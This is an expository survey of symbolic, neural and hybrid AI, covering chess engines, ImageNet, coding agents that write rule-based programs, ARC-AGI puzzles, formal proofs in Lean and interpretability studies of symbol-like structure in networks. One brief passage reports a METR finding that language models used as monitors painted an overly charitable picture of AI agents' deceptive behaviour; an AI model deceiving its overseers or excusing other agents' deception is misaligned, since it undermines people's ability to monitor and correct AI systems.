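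In 2020 Stockfish 12 added a small neural network for judging positions, which made the program considerably stronger. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so Stockfish can update the previous calculation instead of starting again, which makes the network fast enough to use millions of times in a search. In 2024 Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written formula for evaluating positions but kept the explicit search.

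The early networks had learned partly from Stockfish, the program they improved. Stockfish had scored their training positions by searching with its hand-written formula, and searching several moves ahead gives a better score than applying the formula to the current position alone. The network learned to estimate the search's score directly, and Stockfish then used the network in a new search.

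## Rule-based programs, neural networks and hybrids tested on the same tasks

Stockfish's developers could compare a hand-written formula fairly with a neural network because they swapped one for the other and kept the same search. In most comparisons between rules and networks, the systems also differ in data, computing power and the human work behind them. The choice of task matters too, because if blurred boundaries defeat rule-based programs, those programs should fail on vague categories and do well where the rules are exact.

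### Cups and coffee mugs

The 1,000 categories in the ImageNet competition included "cup", "coffee mug", "soup bowl" and "mixing bowl". A program could name five categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as right if the official label was among them. It could therefore list both "cup" and "coffee mug" instead of choosing between them.

The network that won in 2012, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, missed the official label for 15.3% of the photographs. The next-best entry missed it for 26.2%. Both learned to recognise categories such as cups from labelled examples, not from written rules, and both gave graded scores. They differed mainly in how they got their features, the properties used to describe an image. People chose them for the next-best entry, for instance the directions of the edges in small patches of the image, while the network learned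 its own in training.

The result is strong evidence that training finds better features for photographs than engineers do, but only indirect evidence about readable rules, because no serious contender in 2012 relied on them.

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) explored how far a program can get without a neural network inside it. Weng had OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent (a language model that can write, run and revise programs), write programs that play video games. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, the finished program finds the paddle, ball and bricks by their colours and calculates where the ball will land.

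An early version got stuck at 387 points because the ball kept following the same path without hitting any bricks. Codex examined a recording and added a rule to hit the ball off-centre if the score had not risen for a while. That raised the score to 507, and further rules raised it to 864, the maximum.

The ball in Breakout always looks the same, but a cup can be any colour, face any direction and be half hidden behind a teapot. Weng wrote that he could not imagine an agent solving ImageNet in pure Python code without a neural network. This is an informed guess rather than an experimental result, but it fits the history of hand-designed vision systems.

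Programs do much better on visual tasks with exact answers. In *Solve Vision with Code*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents and video-generating networks the same 500 problems. Each problem was a picture and an instruction, and the answer had to be a video of the instruction being carried out. The networks generated the frames directly, while the agents wrote programs that drew them. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 0.923, 0.894 and 0.893. The best video network scored 0.670, even though its developers had trained it on the same families of problems.

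The gap was widest on problems that required locating and measuring objects, where the agents scored 0.93 to 0.96 and the video network 0.49. Luo and colleagues warn that these problems favour code, because a program can filter colours and count pixels exactly. The gap was much smaller on problems about changing objects over time, where the agents scored 0.88 to 0.93 and the video network 0.84.

Some of the agents' programs also did not analyse the picture. The language model had already looked at it and solved the problem, and the program contained the answer and only drew it. Luo and colleagues distinguish these programs from ones that analyse the picture and could solve similar problems.

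### When a neural network writes the rules

A coding agent can now write and maintain rules, the work that made expert systems so expensive. The success of such a program shows that readable rules can do more than the ones people had the resources to write by hand, but not that rule-based AI can manage without neural networks, because a neural network wrote the program, even if the finished program contains none.

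In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave Codex the source code of simulated games and control tasks, and it wrote programs that chose every action. On 15 of 16 tasks, these programs beat neural networks trained by standard trial-and-error methods.

One task was a StarCraft battle in which units that shoot from a distance must avoid enemies that fight up close. A human player might say "retreat when they get too close". Codex's program retreats when the nearest such enemy is within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if the unit has just fired. It won all of its test battles on this map, while the standard network won about 6%. "Too close" is vague and depends on context, but the task only required winning, and two thresholds were enough for that.

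The programs did worse than neural networks at fine physical control. When they learned from recordings alone, without practice, they averaged 59.9 on nine tasks with simulated walking and running bodies, against 80.6 for the best network method. On six tasks with a simulated hand, they averaged 17.4 against 34.8. The laws of motion in these simulators are exact, so vague concepts do not explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that good control requires many small, coordinated adjustments that are hard to put into a short program.

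Reading the source code was not the main reason for the programs' success. When Codex had only a description of each of the 16 tasks and the results of its practice runs, it did better on three tasks than with the code, equally well on five and worse on eight, though most of the losses were small.

In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven coding agents on 12 games from a university programming competition, against 1,920 programs entered by human contestants. The best agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 5.5, ranked first in six games. An agent came first in five of the six games with the shortest rule descriptions, but in only one of the six with the longest.

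Like XCON's maintainers, the agents also found that adding a sensible-looking rule can make a program worse. In a game about mining gold and recruiting heroes, an agent using the model GLM-5.3 rose from 41st place to second. Its biggest gain came from spending upgrades on two heroes while keeping up its mining income. But a change to a four-hero team dropped it to 46th, so it went back to its best earlier version.

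A readable program can be useful even when a language model could do the same job directly. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) gives an example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Using language models to sort AI agents' messages was undesirable because the models had elsewhere given an "overly charitable picture" of agents' deceptive behaviour. A classifier written as a program can also be biased, but people can inspect its rules.

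### Puzzles with exact hidden rules

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule for the change and apply it to a new grid. An answer with one wrong cell counts as wrong. Every puzzle has a different rule, so programmers cannot write all the rules in advance, but each rule is exact. Most people can solve most of the puzzles.

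Case and Danger (2026) attempted these tasks without a neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their system, AlexNot, searches for a short program that turns the "before" grids into the "after" grids. It repeatedly alters promising candidates and tests them again, using built-in pattern-matchers to suggest what to try.

AlexNot favours programs that compress the examples. In an invented case, storing three 10-by-10 grids cell by cell, with ten possible colours, takes about 997 bits, while the instruction "reflect the grid from left to right" takes 20 bits and produces all three. If the instruction gets one cell wrong, recording the correction takes about 12 more bits, for a total of 32. By this measure, a more complicated rule that also covers the odd cell is better only if it adds fewer than 12 bits to the simple one.

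AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public puzzles (13.33%), at a cost of $0.000035 each. Case and Danger present this as proof that purely symbolic reasoning can handle some unfamiliar problems, but say they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

The result also counts against the idea that vagueness is the main obstacle for rule-based programs. AlexNot missed 87% of the puzzles, even though their rules have no borderline cases. A program can easily carry out a rule such as "move each shape down until it touches another", but it has to find that rule among an enormous number of others. If a solver has 22 basic operations, there are about 10,600 ways to chain three of them and about 113 million ways to chain six. If the solver tries every chain, giving it 5,000 times as much computing power lets it search chains fewer than three steps longer.

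A neural network can help by suggesting which rules to try. In *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid around the language model Grok-4. An explicit procedure first divides each grid into objects, treating the most common colour as background and grouping cells that touch, even at a corner. The system then looks for changes that match one of 22 basic patterns, keeps those that recur across the examples, and gives them to the language model as hints. The language model also finds some of the patterns.

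Grok-4 alone scored 16.0% on the public puzzles, and the hybrid scored 24.4%. Without hints, having the model answer several times and taking a vote raised the score to 17.5%, so the hints and the processing behind them added about seven points.

Later systems did far better. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest leaderboard. Several copies of a language model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another step inspects and revises the answers. Like AlexNot, the system searches for explicit programs, but a large neural network proposes them. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to figures Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

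### Why the scores are hard to compare

ARC-AGI-2 has three sets of test puzzles. Anyone can download the public set, so designers can adjust their programs to it, and its solutions may be in language models' training data. ARC Prize uses a semi-private set for the contest leaderboard and for testing companies' models. It keeps a private set for the final contest results.

Case and Danger describe AlexNot's 13.33% as on a par with the top three private-set scores of 2025, the lowest of which was 12.64%. But AlexNot's score is from the public set. With only 120 puzzles, two equally good systems could easily differ by four or five points by chance.

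The same problem affects the combined system. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, which relies mainly on neural networks. The combination scored 31.53% on the leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored 24.03% on the private set, but Das and colleagues list it at 27.6%. AlexNot therefore added about 7.5 or 3.9 points, depending on which NVARC score is the right comparison. Case and Danger also call NVARC purely neural, while Das and colleagues call it a hybrid.

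Even when the test puzzles are hidden, a model can benefit from knowing their format. *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (ARC Prize, 2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colours for the numbers in a grid, although nobody had told it the code or that the task came from ARC. It had probably seen many similar puzzles in training. Knowing the format doesn't give a model the answers, but it helps, and AlexNot could get that knowledge only from its designers.

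Costs also vary enormously:

| System | Puzzle set | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Public | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
| NVARC | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a system that checks and revises its answers | Semi-private | 54% | About $30 |

The last two rows use the same language model. Checking and revising raised its score by 23 points and its cost nearly fortyfold. AlexNot gets by far the most correct answers per dollar, but its low cost doesn't help someone who needs the answer to a particular puzzle it fails to solve.

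The software around a model can matter even more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. NVIDIA (2026) built a system that raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with a special test setup. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to figures Mowshowitz quoted.

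Running offline on limited hardware removes some of these differences. According to Faisal, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 2026 contest, and the winner reached 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Neither public answers nor unlimited spending can explain an improvement of that size.

### Olympiad problems in Lean and in English

Mathematics suits symbolic AI about as well as any subject can, because its concepts have exact definitions and a computer can check its proofs. Lean, a formal language for writing such proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

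In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two hybrids on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. For the first, people translated the problems into the formal language Lean. A neural network proposed steps, a search explored the possibilities, and Lean checked them. The second hybrid handled geometry. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, and took up to three days on some problems. In 2025 a DeepMind language model read the problems in English and wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical language. It scored 35 points, enough for gold, within the students' time limit of four and a half hours.

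Lampinen (2026), in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, concludes that removing the strict symbolic structure improved the performance and generality of DeepMind's system. The comparison shows that an AI system can reach gold-medal standard without a formal language such as Lean, but it is unclear how much Lean limited the earlier system, because the problems, the underlying models and the training also changed between the two years. A controlled test would give one model the same problems and computing power, with and without Lean.

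Language models later solved open research problems. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI wrote in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that it had a version in Lean a day after finding the proof. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, and GeekRadar reported that the main result also has a proof in Lean.

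Lean can be valuable even when it only checks proofs. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 100. After 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of having found at least one. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to look for about three correct proofs among 300 plausible ones. If the model writes its proofs in Lean, a computer can pick out the correct ones.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (the counting numbers and zero). A careless translation can therefore produce a theorem that is true and easy to prove but doesn't answer the original question.

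### Who gets the credit?

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Gary Marcus argues that recent progress supports hybrids. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A leak of its source code revealed a 3,167-line component that he describes as pattern matching in the style of classical symbolic AI. He says Anthropic used explicit code there because language models are too erratic for work that must be exactly right.

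Lampinen, who also worked on the DeepMind paper about symbolic behaviour, thinks this interpretation gives symbols too much credit. He regards equations, programs and Lean as external tools that an intelligent system can use, as a mathematician uses paper or an algebra program. He thinks the intelligence lies in seeing patterns and promising routes to a solution, which neural networks learn to do from experience.

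Lampinen supports this with evidence about people. In one of his studies, participants worked through examples of basic group theory, a branch of algebra, and then did little better than chance on questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians also publish flawed proofs. He argues that such errors would be surprising if the mind were built on exact symbolic reasoning, but are less surprising if people learn formal reasoning with effort and rely on written symbols to keep it accurate.

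One of his examples shows the difference between finding an answer and checking it. In 2026 a language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for almost 90 years. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can reverse it. A simple algebra program can check a counterexample by confirming that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that two different inputs give the same output, so the map can't be reversed. Finding the map was the hard part, and the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that brute force would have been highly unlikely to locate it.

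Marcus's example of Claude Code does not show that explicit code does the reasoning, because explicit code surrounds every language model, including the code that displays a chatbot's answers on a screen. A test that changes one part of a system and keeps the rest is more informative. NVIDIA's result with Claude Opus 5 comes from such a test and supports Marcus, because the same model scored more than three times as high with a different surrounding system.

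Changing the network can have an equally large effect. Luo and colleagues ran 23 openly available models in the same coding tool. The best, GLM-5, scored 0.572, and Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0 because it never used the tool.

When the parts depend on each other like this, the results do not determine how much credit each part deserves. Suppose a network alone solves 30 of 100 problems, its tools alone solve none, and together they solve all 100. Adding the tools to the network raises the score by 70, and adding the network to the tools raises it by 100, so the two gains add up to 170 even though there are only 100 problems.

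Marcus and Lampinen therefore disagree partly about what to count as the intelligent system. Marcus counts the network and its tools together, while Lampinen looks for the part that produces the ideas. Both can accept that current agents use a network to choose when to write and run explicit programs. Tests of the network's outputs cannot settle the separate question of whether the network itself contains something like symbols.

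### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), offered a general explanation for results like these in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems. This helps at first, but general methods eventually perform better because they can use more computing power as it gets cheaper. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

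Sutton's essay named two methods that keep improving with more computing power, learning and search. Search has been part of symbolic AI since the Logic Theorist, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly through massive search. The essay therefore does not simply favour neural networks, although people often cite it against symbolic AI. Its argument counts against hand-written knowledge, whether a rule about cups or a formula for judging chess positions.

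The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. The networks that succeeded at ImageNet are *convolutional*, meaning they apply the same small set of connection strengths at every position in the image. Human designers built this in because moving a cup to the left doesn't change what it is.

In the 2012 network, a unit in the first layer takes input from a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it needs only 363 weights, which the network reuses across the whole picture. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224-by-224 colour image would need 150,528 weights and would have to learn about cups on the left and cups on the right separately. The network's designers had built a fact about the visual world into its structure instead of writing it as a readable rule.

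Case and Danger raise a different objection, about cost, arguing that explicit reasoning can work with little data on ordinary computers and that this would help prevent the concentration of power over AI. AlexNot's price supports their point about cost, but AlexNot scored lower than the systems that solved most of the puzzles. Those systems used large networks and much more computing power, which supports Sutton.

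### Data, computing power and labour

Convolutional networks could recognize handwritten digits around 1990, more than 20 years before the breakthrough on ImageNet. The basic representation already existed, but the breakthrough also required larger datasets, faster processors and better training methods. Someone who compared rules with networks in 1995 and again in 2012 could have reached opposite conclusions about nearly the same kind of network.

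Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the amount of data more directly in one experiment. Codex and several network methods learned from different shares of the same recordings, then had to control a simulated running body. A score of 0 means random movement, and 100 means expert control.

| Share of the recordings | Controller built by Codex | Network trained with CQL | Network trained to copy the recordings |
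|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41.0 | 40.9 | 25.5 |
| 10% | 42.5 | 46.7 | 42.1 |
| 30% | 41.9 | 48.8 | 42.5 |
| 100% | 42.7 | 49.1 | 42.5 |

CQL is a training method that uses recorded rewards and discourages actions the recordings do not cover. With 1% of the data, Codex's controller did about as well as the CQL network, which beat the copying network by 15 points. At that data size, the network's training method mattered more than the choice between Codex's controller and the better network. With more data, the CQL network outperformed Codex's controller.

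For that controller, Codex had selected kernel ridge regression, an older statistical method that predicts an action from similar situations in the recordings. This method is neither a list of rules nor a neural network, so a graded, learned controller does not have to be a neural network.

Counting only the data for the task itself understates how much data the coding agents relied on. In a small maze with a locked door, Codex needed 1,789 practice steps to reach the target, while the fastest-learning network needed 400,000. But the language model behind Codex had already learned from an enormous amount of text and code, which probably included many explanations of keys, doors and mazes. The network started with no such knowledge. The experiment shows that general knowledge reduces the practice needed, but it doesn't show that rules need less data than networks.

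Neural networks also depend on human labour, which is easy to overlook. Tens of thousands of online workers labelled ImageNet's training images. Recognising a cup in a photograph takes a few seconds and no knowledge of logic, whereas Cyc's staff had to write rules in formal logic. Neural networks shifted the human contribution from stating rules to judging examples, which people do much better.

Coding agents may again change how rule-based programs compare with neural networks. Weng argues that many hand-written rules failed because they took too much work to maintain, not because they were too weak. Zhang and colleagues' results support this up to a point. When they shrank the area a maze player could see from 7 by 7 squares to 5 by 5, Codex's programs for four tasks fell from 100% success to 1% or less, which is the brittleness Lenat complained about. Codex then revised the programs once,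 without any new practice, and all four were back above 98%. But when the researchers shortened the units' sight in one of the StarCraft battles, the program's win rate fell to 4%, and the revised version won even less often.

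## Experiments on whether neural networks form symbols inside

Critics argued about what a neural network would need inside it to think long before anyone could inspect a large one. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, the best-known attack on the networks of the day, that thought is *systematic*. As Griffiths and colleagues restate the point, anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", and it would be very odd for a person to understand only one of them.

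A symbolic program is systematic by design, because it builds "X chases Y" and "Y chases X" from the same words and the same rule. It has *compositional structure*, meaning that it builds its representations from reusable parts in definite roles. The design of an ordinary network doesn't guarantee this, so a network could learn one sentence and fail on the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network is a poor model of the mind unless it is systematic, and that any systematic network must be running a symbol system. They argued that such a network only shows how to build a symbol system out of neurons, much as a circuit diagram shows how a computer runs a program. Critics replied that specially designed networks could be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, and that people are less systematic than they claimed.

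Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument bears on whether intelligence requires symbols. If they were right, today's language models have symbols inside them, and the models' success supports Newell and Simon's claim that symbols are necessary. The argument has nothing to do with vagueness, since "dogs chase cats" can describe a clear case.

### Three positions

Replying to his own critics in 1988, Smolensky set out several possible relations between networks and symbols. Three of them still define the debate, and the first two correspond to the "radical" and "implementational" connectionism described earlier:

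| Position | Relation between the network and symbols | What researchers should find inside |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | Symbolic descriptions are loose talk that a theory of the network can replace | No systematic match with a symbolic structure |
| Implementationalism | The network runs a symbol system, as a computer runs a program | An exact match |
| Limitivism | The network approaches a symbol system without exactly becoming one | A close but imperfect match |

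Limitivism is Smolensky's own view. The bowl neuron from an earlier section shows what he meant by a limit. Making its response steeper brings it closer to a hard rule, but it would follow one exactly only if the steepness were infinite. Smolensky listed other limits of this kind, such as unlimited learning time and no overlap between the patterns in memory. On this view, symbolic explanations can be scientifically useful within a certain range even though they are never exactly true.

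Some philosophers doubt that an intermediate position is possible. Terry Horgan and John Tienson proposed that thinking uses language-like representations, but that any rules stated in terms of those representations have exceptions. Aizawa (1994), in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument*, objected that a network cannot work this way because exact formulas govern its units. Once it is specified which patterns of activity stand for which thoughts, those formulas also determine which thoughts follow which, so the thoughts follow exact rules too.

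Horgan and Tienson had replied that many different patterns can stand for the same thought. They also required a rule to be general enough to form part of a program, which excludes a giant list of inputs and outputs. Aizawa rejected both replies. Whoever is right about the philosophy, the second reply matters for AI because a programmer cannot use a rule that exists only as such a list.

### How a list of numbers can hold a sentence

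A network represents a sentence as a vector, and it is not obvious how a vector could record who chases whom. If "dogs" is (2, 1) and "cats" is (1, 3), adding them gives (3, 4) whichever animal does the chasing.

*Tensor product representations*, which Smolensky proposed as a solution, use a second set of vectors for roles. The words that occupy the roles are called fillers. To bind a filler to a role, the system multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. It then adds up the results for all the pairs. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1), and leave out the verb:

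| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Bind "dogs" (2, 1) to subject (1, 1) | 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Bind "cats" (1, 3) to object (1, −1) | 1, −1, 3, −3 |
| Add them to get "dogs chase cats" | 3, 1, 4, −2 |

The same steps give 3, −1, 4, 2 for "cats chase dogs", so the two sentences now differ.

To recover the subject, the system takes the sentence two numbers at a time, multiplies each pair by the subject role (1, 1), adds, and divides by 2. The first pair gives (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 and the second gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1, so the subject is (2, 1), or "dogs". With the object role, the pairs give (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 and (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, so the object is (1, 3), or "cats".

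None of the four numbers stands for "dogs" or for "subject", and someone who saw only "3, 1, 4, −2" would have no reason to suspect that they encode a sentence. But any process that multiplies them by the right role can recover the structure.

Recovery is exact here because the two role vectors are at right angles. If they overlapped slightly, the same procedure might return "dogs" plus a tenth of "cats". A more elaborate calculation can often correct this error, but a network that uses the simple one will behave only approximately like a symbol system.

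### Replacing part of a network with a formula

Smolensky had offered tensor products as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a team that included Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at the same structure through training. Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. Train a network on a task, or take one that is already trained.
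2. Choose a set of fillers and roles. Then fit a tensor product formula so that, for each input, it produces a vector as close as possible to the network's own.
3. Give the formula's vector to the rest of the network in place of the original, and count how often the network still produces the right output.

McCoy and colleagues' simplest networks reversed lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of each network compressed the list into a single vector, and the other half wrote the reversed list from that vector. All ten copies scored 100% on new lists. The researchers then replaced the first half with a formula that combined each letter with its role, defined as its position counted from both ends of the list. Every copy still reversed at least 99.98% of the test lists correctly.

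Counting positions only from the right worked nearly as well as counting from both ends. Counting only from the left worked badly, which makes sense for a task that starts with the last letter. Giving all the letters the same role, which records the letters but not their order, also worked badly.

The formula could have failed, because it is very rigid. If roles are positions from the left, for example, then the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, has to equal the vector for V M Z. A network's vectors need not satisfy such equations. The number of adjustable numbers in the formula does not by itself explain the success either. A scheme that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours had 729 roles, against 21 for positions from both ends, but it fitted worse.

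McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four network designs and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. The average accuracy after replacement was 97.3% in the worst combination and above 99% in all the others. They also trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original order does not matter. The formula without positions worked well for these networks, so they did not need to keep the order.

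### From letters to language models

The next experiments used seven language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A language model has a separate vector for each token, but the vector for a full stop can carry information about the whole sentence before it. McCoy and colleagues trained a second network, the unpacker, to reconstruct a sentence from that one vector. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it succeeded every time. A formula with the roles subject, verb and object could replace the vectors without errors.

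With more complicated sentences, positions in the word order fitted better than grammatical roles. The full stops therefore seem to have stored mainly word order, which is a symbolic structure but a less sophisticated one than a linguist's sentence diagram.

These results show what information the vectors contain, but not whether the language models use it, because the unpacker read the vectors rather than the models themselves. To test this, McCoy and colleagues gave one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. They replaced its vectors for the whole input, in every layer, and let the model finish each task itself. With roles suited to each task, such as "adjective describing the object", accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points.

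They also edited one part of a structure and left the rest alone. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added its vector for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. The model should then respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Here are some of the edits and how often they had exactly the intended effect:

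| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change 3 to 8 in sums like −2 + 3 × −4, so the answer changes from −14 to −34 | 97.8% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a clause beginning with "who" from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a phrase like "near the gardener" from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Change which function a piece of code calls | 95% |

The mean accuracy across 31 kinds of edit was 0.903. Editing the vector at a word was usually enough to change that word. Changing a word's role required editing the vectors of later words too, so GPT-OSS stores the structure across much of the sentence.

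A network could pass many of these tests with a separate, unrelated code for every pair, such as "cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object", which is the piecemeal arrangement Fodor and Pylyshyn complained about. To check, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting the formula. For example, they might fit it without any lists that had C in third place, then use it to predict the network's vector for such a list. If the codes were unrelated, the formula would place the unfamiliar letters correctly only by chance, which is one time in six when there are three of them. It did much better than chance for all the networks except GPT-OSS doing arithmetic and one of the letter networks.

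### Are the symbols exact?

McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism. One reason is that the edits worked about nine times out of ten, whereas an edit to a true symbol system would always work. Another reason is that the unpacker, surprisingly, did better with the formula's imitations of the vectors from GPT-OSS's middle layer than with the vectors themselves, although it had trained only on the originals. It reconstructed 96% of the complicated sentences without a mistake from the imitations, compared with 71% from the originals.

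They infer that the original vectors have a somewhat imprecise symbolic structure, that the unpacker learned to use it, and that the formula supplied a more precise version. The unpacker could hardly have learned to use this structure if the original vectors lacked it.

The result counts heavily against eliminativism but only weakly against implementationalism. A language model's vectors also have to help it predict the next word, so they probably contain more than a record of the sentence. Exact symbols mixed with other information might be as hard to unpack as inexact symbols. An edit can also fail because the formula's estimate of a vector is slightly off, even if the network's own symbols are exact.

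### Variables in a language model

DISCOVER describes how networks store a structure, not how they work with it. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced the processing of a simple rule through the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Their prompts contained two complete examples and one incomplete one, made of random words:

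- table green table
- river cold river
- lamp seven ...

After "lamp, seven", the next word should be "lamp" if the prompt follows the pattern ABA, or "seven" if it follows ABB. The words are random, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Llama 3 got 95% of these prompts right. Gary Marcus and others had used similar patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old babies learn abstract rules.

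Yang and colleagues found three groups of *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. They work in sequence:

1. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the words in each example. At the second "table", they register that it repeats the first word, so it counts as an A.
2. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* look at how the earlier examples ended and predict that the next item will be an A.
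3. In the later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that is the A in the current example, "lamp", and the model produces it.

A conventional program does something similar when it works with a variable called A and then looks up the variable's value.

To test the first stage, the researchers compared examples such as "table green table" and "green table table". Both end with the same word, but that word is an A in the first and a B in the second. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from a prompt of the second kind into one of the first kind, the model shifted towards answering "seven". Disabling the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost none were left.

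The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the activity for A depended mostly on its role but also slightly on the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

### A counter that nobody programmed

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) examines whether networks develop numbers. The networks saw 1 to 20 marks followed by a signal, then had to produce the same number of marks and stop. The training data contained no numerals. It also left out sequences of 4, 9, 14 and 17 marks, to test the networks on quantities they had never seen.

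Grant and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward, to produce as many marks after a signal as came before it. A programmer might do this with a counter that goes up by one for each mark before the signal and down by one for each mark after it, stopping at zero. Grant and colleagues found such a counter in the networks. They located the part of the summary that seemed to hold the count and copied it from one sequence to another. In the best cases, the network then usually produced the number of marks that the new count required.

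No single unit held the count. In one network, the activity of two units visibly rose and fell with the count, but transferring that activity gave the right behaviour only about 40% of the time. The counter was also graded. Transfers worked less well when the numbers were larger or when the old and new counts were far apart, whereas a computer's counter is equally reliable at 3 and 19.

Small transformers solved the problem differently, by recounting the whole sequence at every step instead of keeping a running count. In effect, they added 1 for each mark before the signal and subtracted 1 for each mark after it. When the researchers replaced a transformer's latest internal state with one from another sequence, the transformer's behaviour hardly changed. Grant and colleagues proved that a transformer with too few layers cannot carry a running count forward internally. Such a transformer could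 keep a running count by writing out its working, which fits Lampinen's view of symbols as external tools.

One of their tests also shows how a search for symbols can mislead. In a version of the task where the marks before and after the signal were identical, Grant and colleagues tried to match the recurrent networks to two programs, the counter above and another with two counters that both go up until they are equal. Neither program fitted well under a strict matching method, but both fitted more than 95% of the time under a more flexible one, because subtracting one of the two counters from the other gives the single counter. The flexible method did not fit every program they tried, but a good fit was not enough to identify the program the network was using.

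### Varied data matter more than design

The design of the transformer seems well suited to handling symbols. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested whether this design explains the mechanisms that Yang and colleagues found. They trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns with one complete example each. Then they replaced a network's average activity for A with its average activity for B, and measured how often the network switched to the other rule's answer (the *flip rate*). A high flip rate suggests that the network uses an abstract A and B.

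| What changed | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: flip rate near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 100 words: 5% | 500 words or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

The network's design made little difference to the flip rate. When Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that might help with symbols, the rate stayed at 90% or higher. It reached 100% in a plain network with no attention, though that network needed about twice as many training steps as a transformer to learn the task.

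The networks with 100 words and two rules answered new prompts correctly while their flip rate was still only 5%, so a network can do this task without the symbolic mechanism. Their flip rate rose sharply with much more training.

The mechanism did seem to help with less familiar problems. In another experiment, some words appeared only as A during training and others only as B, and the researchers then swapped them. When every word had a fixed role in training, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed after the swap, apparently because they had learned which words go where, but networks with larger vocabularies handled it.

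Li and Webb's networks reproduced only the first of the three stages found in Llama 3. The networks inferred the rule with symbol abstraction heads but applied it differently, so the result about design may not hold for the whole mechanism in a large model.

### What this implies about people

Griffiths and colleagues argue instead that the abilities once taken as evidence of symbols in the human mind are no longer evidence for them, because neural networks have these abilities without built-in symbols.

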